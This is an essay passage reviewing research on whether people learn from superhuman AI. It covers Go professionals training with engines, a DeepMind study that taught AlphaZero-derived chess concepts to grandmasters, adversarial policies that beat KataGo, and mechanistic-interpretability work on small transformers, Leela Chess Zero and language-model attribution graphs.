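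Choi and colleagues date the change a little earlier, to February 2017, when a program called Leela adopted methods like AlphaGo's. But in their fitted trend, the improvement is only about 0.22 points in the first quarter after that date and grows each quarter after that. A rise that stayed small until late 2017 would look much the same. They also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional strength, so having a computer to practise with was not enough.

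Professionals seem to have learned little from watching superhuman games and a good deal from querying a superhuman engine. The engine gave them winning percentages and lines of moves, which are just more answers, so the 2020 study is too generous in concluding that players benefited from seeing its reasoning process. Choi and colleagues write that AI "does not yet explain why a particular choice has better outcomes". The tools let players ask about their own mistakes and get an immediate reply. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said that going over games with other players had become almost meaningless by comparison.

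### Whether players memorised openings

Memorising the engine's opening moves could have produced all of this without any new understanding. Shin and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched the engine's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Players also replied better to opponents who had just left the engine's recommended line. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the collection had played before, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved.

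To see whether the new moves were just the engine's discoveries, the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the collection, dated as if they came before AlphaGo. A human move that copied one of these sequences would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests count against word-for-word memorisation, but they don't rule out a looser kind. Much of a Go opening takes place in the corners, and a player can use a memorised corner sequence in a game whose overall position is new. A player may also remember an engine's second choice or the punishment for a common mistake, since the tools show these too. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' extra gains were greatest for exact matches with the engine's first choice and smaller for matches with any of its top five. That looks more like learning particular moves than learning why several moves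 are good.

The improvement also fades as the game goes on. In the Korean games it was concentrated in the first 50 moves, and moves 51 to 140 were no closer to the engine's than before. Choi and colleagues likewise found that younger players had gained an advantage over older ones of 0.20 points over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 over the first 180. Middle-game positions rarely repeat, so playing them well depends on judgement that carries over to new positions. If players had absorbed the engine's general judgement, their middle-game play should have improved at least somewhat.

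But middle games may have become harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the different parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They repeated this to build a table of links between the parts. The table's largest eigenvalue, which they call the tension of the position, is high when one move can affect many areas at once.

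Go professionals after 2016 kept more tension on the board than those who played between 2000 and 2015. Players now have to deal with more at once, so they may have improved somewhat even if their number of middle-game mistakes hasn't changed. But tension began rising around 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so superhuman engines can't have started the trend. People still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

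Players seem to have learned more than a list of moves, and they can use some of what they learned in positions they haven't studied. But none of these studies asked them to explain the moves, so we don't know how many could say why their new openings work. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked at professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI had advanced knowledge but reduced diversity, which may be a drawback. Less diversity needn't conflict with the rise in novelty, since players can all leave the old patterns and still play more like one another.

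### A weakness in the engines

Go professionals had been studying with superhuman engines for about five years when researchers found that a simple strategy could beat the engines. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to defeat the engine KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around one of the program's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring. The attack can work even when KataGo searches ten million positions before each move.

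One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman engines without a computer's help. In the terms Chen and colleagues used, Go professionals had come closer to $f$, the truth about which moves are good, but had missed an important fact about $g$, what the engine does. The expert learned something about $g$ that carried over from one engine to others.

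This is only indirect evidence about what professionals understood, because they used engines to improve their play against people and had little reason to look for strange positions in which an engine would play badly. But it shows that someone can learn a lot from an engine's answers without knowing where those answers are unreliable.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the attack less successful but did not stop it. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. The developer added more examples in February 2024, but another attacker still won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions a move. These later attacks put different shapes inside the ring, all of which a human player could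 easily handle.

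## Four grandmasters taught concepts from inside AlphaZero

Go players who study with an engine choose their own questions and get back moves and percentages. In a more ambitious project with chess, researchers at DeepMind searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people might not have, then used what they found to choose positions to show four of the world's best players.

### Human concepts in the network

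Earlier work had looked for chess concepts that people already knew. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its network might have represented chess in a way unrelated to ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this with linear probes, which are simple formulas used to test whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations.

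A concept here is any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the rules came from Stockfish, an engine whose programmers had written human ideas like king safety into its code. The researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the activations $z$ of one layer for each, and fitted

$$g(z) = w^\top z + b$$

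to the concept's value. The formula multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the total into a probability. If something this simple predicts the concept well on new positions, the network must already have done most of the work of computing it.

The probes found many human concepts. They did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but improved quickly as AlphaZero trained past about 32,000 of its million steps. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, and the weight for each piece settled near the value that beginners learn.

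Before he saw any of these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training by studying their games. He thought that it understood piece values well by 32,000 training steps and later learned which attacks on a king would succeed. The probes indicated roughly the same order of learning. So an expert can describe in words some of what a network has learned, at least when the expert already knows the concepts.

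A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues' concepts also mostly concerned the early layers. They used an automatic method to look for patterns in the later layers and could not explain most of what it found. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero reached its full strength. They end the paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

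### From lines of play to a concept vector

A probe needs examples of a concept that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had named, so they took their examples from AlphaZero's search. Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and chooses the line it rates best. If a plan guides that choice, some pattern should be stronger in the activations along the preferred line than in those along a rejected line.

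They looked for this something as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations that stands for one concept. Write $z_t^+$ for a layer's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ for its activations at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \;\geq\; v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

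The product $v^\top z$ is a position's score for the concept, and the preferred line must score at least as high as each rejected line at every step. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to exactly zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The zero vector would meet these conditions trivially, so a usable version must also require a positive gap between the scores. The problem is convex, so if no small change can improve a solution, no other solution is better.

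Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 0 and 1 in the preferred line and 1, 0 and 3 in a rejected one. The first activation is higher in the preferred line and the third is lower, so either difference could explain the choice. Now add a second rejected line with values 3, 0 and 3. A higher first activation can no longer explain the choice, because AlphaZero rejected this line even though its first activation is the highest of the three lines.

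Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between the two might be arbitrary. They also ran the calculation with the inequality reversed, to find plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

One of the layers they used has 16,384 activations, while a line of ten positions gives only a few dozen conditions. A great many vectors satisfy so few conditions, and the one with the smallest entries may reflect only an accident of that position, so most of the remaining work was discarding vectors.

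### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

To test whether a vector captured something general, the researchers looked for other positions where the same score was higher for AlphaZero's preferred line than for a rejected line at every step. They called these positions the concept's prototypes. They then tried to teach the concept to another network.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that could play chess but had not learned the concept. Its top move matched the final version's in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

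The student learned much more from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, so the grandmasters did not have to study patterns that had arisen by chance. However, a concept that a network can learn through thousands of small adjustments may still be too hard for a person who sees only a few examples.

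The researchers tried to ensure that the concepts were new in two ways. They first restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since an idea that separates those versions is one AlphaZero learned late. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 percent against the other.

They then compared each concept with human games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation in grandmasters' games and in AlphaZero's own. Call these patterns $u_i^h$ and $u_i^a$. The novelty score measures how much worse the human patterns are at rebuilding the concept vector:

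$$\min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the values that make each fit as close as possible. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of patterns $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every thousand original candidates passed both tests.

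However, the "human" patterns are AlphaZero's activations on human games. They reflect what happens in those games as AlphaZero represents it, which may differ from what grandmasters know. A player can know an idea for years but seldom use it because opponents anticipate it, and such an idea could be mistaken for a new one.

The overall difference between the two sets of games is also modest. In the layer with 16,384 activations, positions from AlphaZero's games vary in 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games in 7,857, about 5 percent fewer. More varied boards don't seem to explain the difference, since the raw positions from AlphaZero's games vary in slightly fewer directions than those from human games.

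### The lesson and the scores

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they tried four new positions for each concept. Positions were randomly assigned to the first or third phase.

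Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that all four grandmasters did better after the lesson. They think the players might have gained deeper insights if their time to learn from the solutions had not been limited.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
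| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version lists the last result as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports for that player fits 7 of 16. If 7 of 16 is right, the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, or from 25 to 46 percent.

The players studied chess positions with solutions, as in a puzzle book. AlphaZero's internals determined which positions were included, but the players never saw a concept vector or an activation. Schut and colleagues chose this format because strong players already train this way, and because a written description might have been wrong. They also didn't label the positions, so the players didn't know which ones belonged to the same concept.

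### A concept that one player seemed to learn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. In one of the first four, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero puts it on a more advanced square, where a black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose.

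This looks like a waste of time, but Black's pawn has moved forward and can't go back, which leaves a gap in the black king's shelter. A few moves later White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually counted as six together. This would normally be a bad trade, but with the black pawn on its new square, White comes out better. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, White would be losing.

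In another of the four puzzles, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that covers important squares. One purpose becomes clear only five moves later, when White offers a pawn near its own king. Players learn not to open lines towards their own king, but here Black's pieces are too badly placed to take advantage. The grandmaster could explain several benefits of the queen move after seeing AlphaZero's line, and called the later pawn advance "not natural".

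Both plans start with a modest move that improves White's position and prepares a sacrifice that most players would dismiss. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in similar terms, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. Strong players already provoke pawn moves and sacrifice queens, but the grandmaster was surprised that these ideas belonged in these positions.

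### Whether the players learned the concepts

On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far luck might have shifted that average, but this is too small to fit the paper's other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. However that gain is split among the concepts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still fairly unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12, particularly as the results for all 13 concepts came from only four people.

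The numbers are too small to show that people could learn eight of the concepts but not the other five. Suppose all 13 were equally learnable, and the lesson raised a player's chance of solving any puzzle from 25 to 46 percent. With four puzzles before and four after, luck would leave about five concepts without a gain, including two with a loss, as happened here. A player who made no progress on a concept may have found it too hard or may have drawn harder puzzles in the third phase.

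Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. After seeing AlphaZero choose a different move in all 12 positions, the first grandmaster had good reason to distrust the natural move in the next 12, whatever concepts they contained. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but reply that players this strong always look for unusual ideas, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but the same players had missed three-quarters of the moves in the first phase, so a general hint could still have helped them considerably.

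The researchers could have settled the matter with a control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, with solutions, and then took the same final test. They made this comparison for the student network but not for the people. Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, and improved more on them than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may simply be unusually good chess lessons.

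The marking may also have counted some good moves as wrong, because the researchers accepted an answer only if it matched AlphaZero's solution. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at a well-known opening in which many players consider two replies equally good. Before any search, the four networks gave one of these replies probabilities of 5.5, 92.8, 88.9 and 7.7 percent. A player who chose the second network's top move would be marked wrong if graded against the first. The problem is probably smaller in the puzzles, because AlphaZero normally searches before choosing a move and Schut and colleagues filtered out lines of nearly equal value when they searched for concepts.

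AlphaZero also plays for the best result against perfect replies. A grandmaster plays on a clock, against a tired opponent, and may sensibly prefer a plan that is slightly worse but much easier to carry out. Nobody retested the four players weeks later, and the study did not measure whether their tournament games changed.

### A new concept or a better eye

The players handled some new positions without the machine's help, which is part of understanding. There is less evidence that they could explain why the moves worked. The researchers asked them to write down their thoughts at every stage, and the published comments include sensible reasons for particular moves, but each comment concerns a single position. A player who had learned the concept itself should be able to say what several positions have in common, or at least sort mixed positions into the right groups, and the researchers didn't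 ask the players to do either.

Schut and colleagues had trouble stating the concepts too. They describe the concept behind AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A player given this description would hardly know when to do it. They also built a graph that links the new concept vectors to familiar ones, with stronger links between concepts that are related and often occur together. The graph links the concept behind the queen sacrifice to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those links help place it among ideas that players know, but many other plans also gain space.

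The researchers argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, because the words already have meanings. A really new idea may need a new word. This is true but incomplete, because people usually learn new words through examples and definitions together. The grandmasters had four examples of each concept and no definition.

The grandmasters seem more likely to have got better at spotting ideas they already knew than to have learned new ones. It takes thousands of hours to build up a master's stock of familiar patterns, and each player studied only 12 or 16 of AlphaZero's solutions, too few to add much to it. But they could have become more willing to consider known ideas in positions where they used to dismiss them. Schut and colleagues suspect that human and machine chess differ mainly in which ideas get considered in a given position. People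 learn early which ideas are relevant in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero has no such habits and, for example, gives less weight to the value of the pieces. On this view, studying the solutions loosened a few of the players' habits, which is useful even if nobody can name what they learned.

### Putting an engine's ideas into words

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other grandmasters. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the players' individual answers are private. The study's prototypes are public, though, so other researchers could check AlphaZero's solutions with a different engine or give the puzzles to new players, including a control group.

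It also isn't known how far the concepts taught to the grandmasters extend beyond ordinary chess, because nobody has tested them there. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. It tests a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching, on Chess960, a version that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The network's strength falls to nearly amateur level, so some of what it learned seems to depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. A person who understood why a plan works should be able to adapt it when the pieces start elsewhere.

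More of the recent work tries to provide verbal explanations, which the grandmasters did not have. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), researchers had by 2025 combined concepts from inside chess engines with a language model to produce commentary, but only for a move that someone had already chosen. The paper presents QUEEN, a language model that picks the move and explains it. The paper argues that a stronger player can give better explanations. That helps if the explanation reflects how the model chose the move, but a strong player can also give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

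*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) gives a language model either a tree of an engine's best moves and the likely replies, or a list of the concepts behind them. The model has to write a short description that would let another player carry out the strategy. This is a sensible standard because a description that merely sounds right won't help anyone find the next move.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score explanations by whether their ideas hold up in new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly. They tended to describe features of the current position and miss ideas that would carry over to others. Press and Golubev then had the same models use BinProp, a method that looks for properties that appear after one move but not after another. In a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, for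 example, it compares what follows Anand's pawn move with what follows the one Stockfish preferred. The average score nearly tripled, and the method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

Like Schut and colleagues' method, BinProp contrasts what happens after a better move with what happens after a worse one, but it searches for a difference that a language model can put into words. This makes the result much easier to teach. It may also miss the ideas that Schut and colleagues were after, if those can't be described briefly in the vocabulary that chess players and language models share. Press and Golubev's automatic score measures whether an idea generalises, but not whether a person could learn it. A trial could compare the two approaches by giving one group of players AlphaZero's puzzles alone and another group the same puzzles with a written idea.

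Schut and colleagues suggest instead adding a way for players to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Go professionals learned much more once they could do this with their engines. A grandmaster who could play out the natural bishop move might see for himself why the black pawn matters.

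## Taking neural networks apart to see how they compute

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to choose chess positions, but they didn't work out how the network gets from a position to a move. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps that many kinds of trained networks carry out between input and output, and to describe them in terms a person can follow. In Chen and colleagues' notation, these researchers study $g$, the rule the model follows, and may learn a lot about it without learning anything new about $f$.

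### Addition on a circle

The clearest success involves a tiny network that does simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. This is modular addition, which people use when they add five hours to ten o'clock and get three. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the input, and a block of neurons then processes the result. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it got almost all the others right.

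The network turns each number into angles. For an input $a$ it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, which places $a$ at a point on a circle. It then combines the two inputs using a formula from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, each possible answer $c$ gets a score, which is roughly

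$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when $c$ is the correct remainder, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Suppose the modulus is 7 and the sum is 5 + 4. The total is 9, so the answer should be 2. With the frequencies $k=1$ and $k=2$, the scores are:

| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
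|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but adding a second makes its lead much larger. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

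Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. For 433 of its 512 neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with a value calculated from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy stayed the same, and the loss, a measure of error, rose by only 3 percent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the part the researchers couldn't explain was slightly hurting its performance.

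These tests check the account's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A pocket calculator can be behaviourally faithful to Nanda's network, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it doesn't represent numbers as points on a circle, as the network does.

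Nanda and colleagues also used what they had found to explain grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, then much later abruptly start getting new sums right. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they saw the circular method develop gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the answers to new sums were still wrong. They could not have seen this from the answers alone. The network's accuracy jumped only when training had removed the memorised answers that were getting in the way.

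### Corrections and extensions

The account was less general than it first seemed. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different method for the same task, and that one network can run several methods in parallel. They named Nanda's method the clock and one of the alternatives the pizza. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and reads the answer from its direction. When the points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network is least certain in these cases, which would surprise a person who had studied only the clock.

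*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without attention use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. It proposes that both implement the same abstract algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already extended the original account to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list.

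Modular multiplication seemed much messier. When researchers broke the network's weights down into the waves that had worked for addition, they found every frequency and no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these were the wrong waves, and that the right ones show that the network converts multiplication into addition. For example, with modulus 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 is $3^4$ and 5 is $3^5$ (ignoring multiples of 7), their product is $3^9$, which is the same as $3^3$, or 6. The network can add the exponents on a circle just as it would add ordinary numbers.

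The weights had contained this pattern from the start, but people needed a particular piece of number theory to recognise it. Encouragingly, a network that looked hopeless to understand had a simple explanation. But the example also means that people may fail to understand a superhuman model because they haven't yet invented the mathematics that would make it look simple.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

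Researchers can easily persuade themselves that they understand a network, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring understanding objectively, by the length of a proof of the network's accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network has to try every input to prove how accurate it is, but knowing how it works should let them skip most of the cases, so a shorter proof is evidence of better understanding. This is close to the idea of understanding as compression.

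Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to into their output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 12, 40, 39 and 5, a network puts roughly 77 percent of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, which is enough for it to pick 40.

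Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers reduced this by considering only inputs with at most three different numbers. This works because attention blends the numbers' contributions, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. For the shortest proofs, the researchers also used what they had learned about how the attention and copying work.

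| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network's parts fit together | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also what each part does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are right 99.9 percent of the time, so the last guarantee is far too low. A proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't account for. Gross and colleagues' description left out many small irregularities in the weights. These hardly matter in practice, but the proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer at once. The guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely, as they should be if the method measures how faithful an explanation is.

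*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for comparing mechanistic explanations, however researchers found them. Nobody can improve the score by sounding confident, which is an advantage over the tests of people described earlier. But the proofs are short only by a computer's standards. A person can't follow two million operations, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks. The worst-case errors also grow from one component to the next, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on a model with a hundred layers.

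### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any person. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its 109-million-parameter network without the search that normally goes with it. The network alone processes a position once and suggests a move. Its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600, which is very strong but not clearly superhuman. The researchers wanted to know whether the network only recognises familiar patterns or also computes what will happen a few moves later.

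"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook's move before the knight has moved.

Leela's network has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could look for this information on h4. They made a small change to the position that affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then reran the original position with one square's activations copied in from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. In one of the middle layers, patching the square of the player's next move had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of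 the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, apart from those with an obvious role, had less than a third of that effect on the researchers' scale.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, greatly reduced the chance of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also read the player's next move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

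This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. However, the puzzles are 2.5 percent of the original set, and the selection favoured sacrifices, where the effects were stronger. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also don't know why the squares of the opponent's reply matter so much less than those of the player's own next move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and that it considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves partway through its layers and then gets wrong. It concludes that look-ahead still takes place but that preferences learned in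 training override the result. So even a correct account of one mechanism may not predict the move.

This work has not made anyone better at chess, and there is little reason to expect it to. The researchers chose to study look-ahead because people already know what it is. They can now partly explain how the network finds a forced mate, but not how it evaluates a quiet position like the one in which AlphaZero retreated its queen to c1.

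### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers can't use the squares of a board to decide where to look in a language model. Individual neurons aren't much help either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the activations rather than single neurons.

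They find features by training a second network, often called a dictionary. In a simple version, it takes a list of activations $x$ and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

The list $a$ has a value for every feature in the dictionary, and $\hat{y}$ is an attempt to reproduce the output $y$ of the model's neurons. Training reduces the error $\|\hat{y}-y\|^2$ plus a penalty for active features, so that only a few are active at a time. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

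In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used the features to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another while the model processes a particular text. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activity times the weight connecting it to the second.

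In one example, a smaller model completes the acronym for an invented name, "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt gives the first letter, N, and the model adds DAG. In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing their first letter in the right place, and those features activate others for writing "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that starts with N. The researchers check graphs like this by strengthening or weakening a feature in the model and seeing whether the other features change as the graph predicts. The other features mostly do.

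The full graph can have millions of links even for a short text. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least important parts, which typically cuts the features and other nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. Someone who can hold four things in mind has to group the features and follow a few paths at a time. The diagram published in a paper is much simpler than the graph it came from.

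When the group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, it got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and its published examples came from those successes. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of human work, even if it was only tens of words long. Each graph explains one word or piece of a word in the output. At three hours per word, tracing a 500-word answer would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

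The graphs also leave things out. When the researchers replace the smaller model's neurons with features from their best dictionary, the most likely next word stays the same in only half of a set of moderately difficult cases. They add correction terms to each graph to restore the exact output, but nobody knows what those terms mean. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why. The group later acknowledged that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

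Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs on open models in May 2025, but said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that they only partly reveal a model's steps. Smaller graphs may be possible, since Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model's computation, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its most likely outputs. But even a small part of a computation with billions of steps can be far too large for a person to follow.

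### Words a model is ready to write

A method published in July 2026 gives much shorter results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look at an activation in the middle of a model and ask which words it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. They measure this with

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

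Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first changes the second. Averaging over a thousand texts picks out words that the activations tend to lead to in general, not just in one text. In this method, called the Jacobian lens, the researchers multiply a list of activations by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step to get a ranked list of words.

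In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In another test, they told the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "soccer", and when they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

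They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that the lens can express in words and the rest. The first part accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the activations. Swapping this part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest instead.

About 25 of these word directions are active at a time. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the words overlap in meaning, and that later analyses found only about six separate ideas. A person can take in a list that short much more quickly than a graph with tens of thousands of links.

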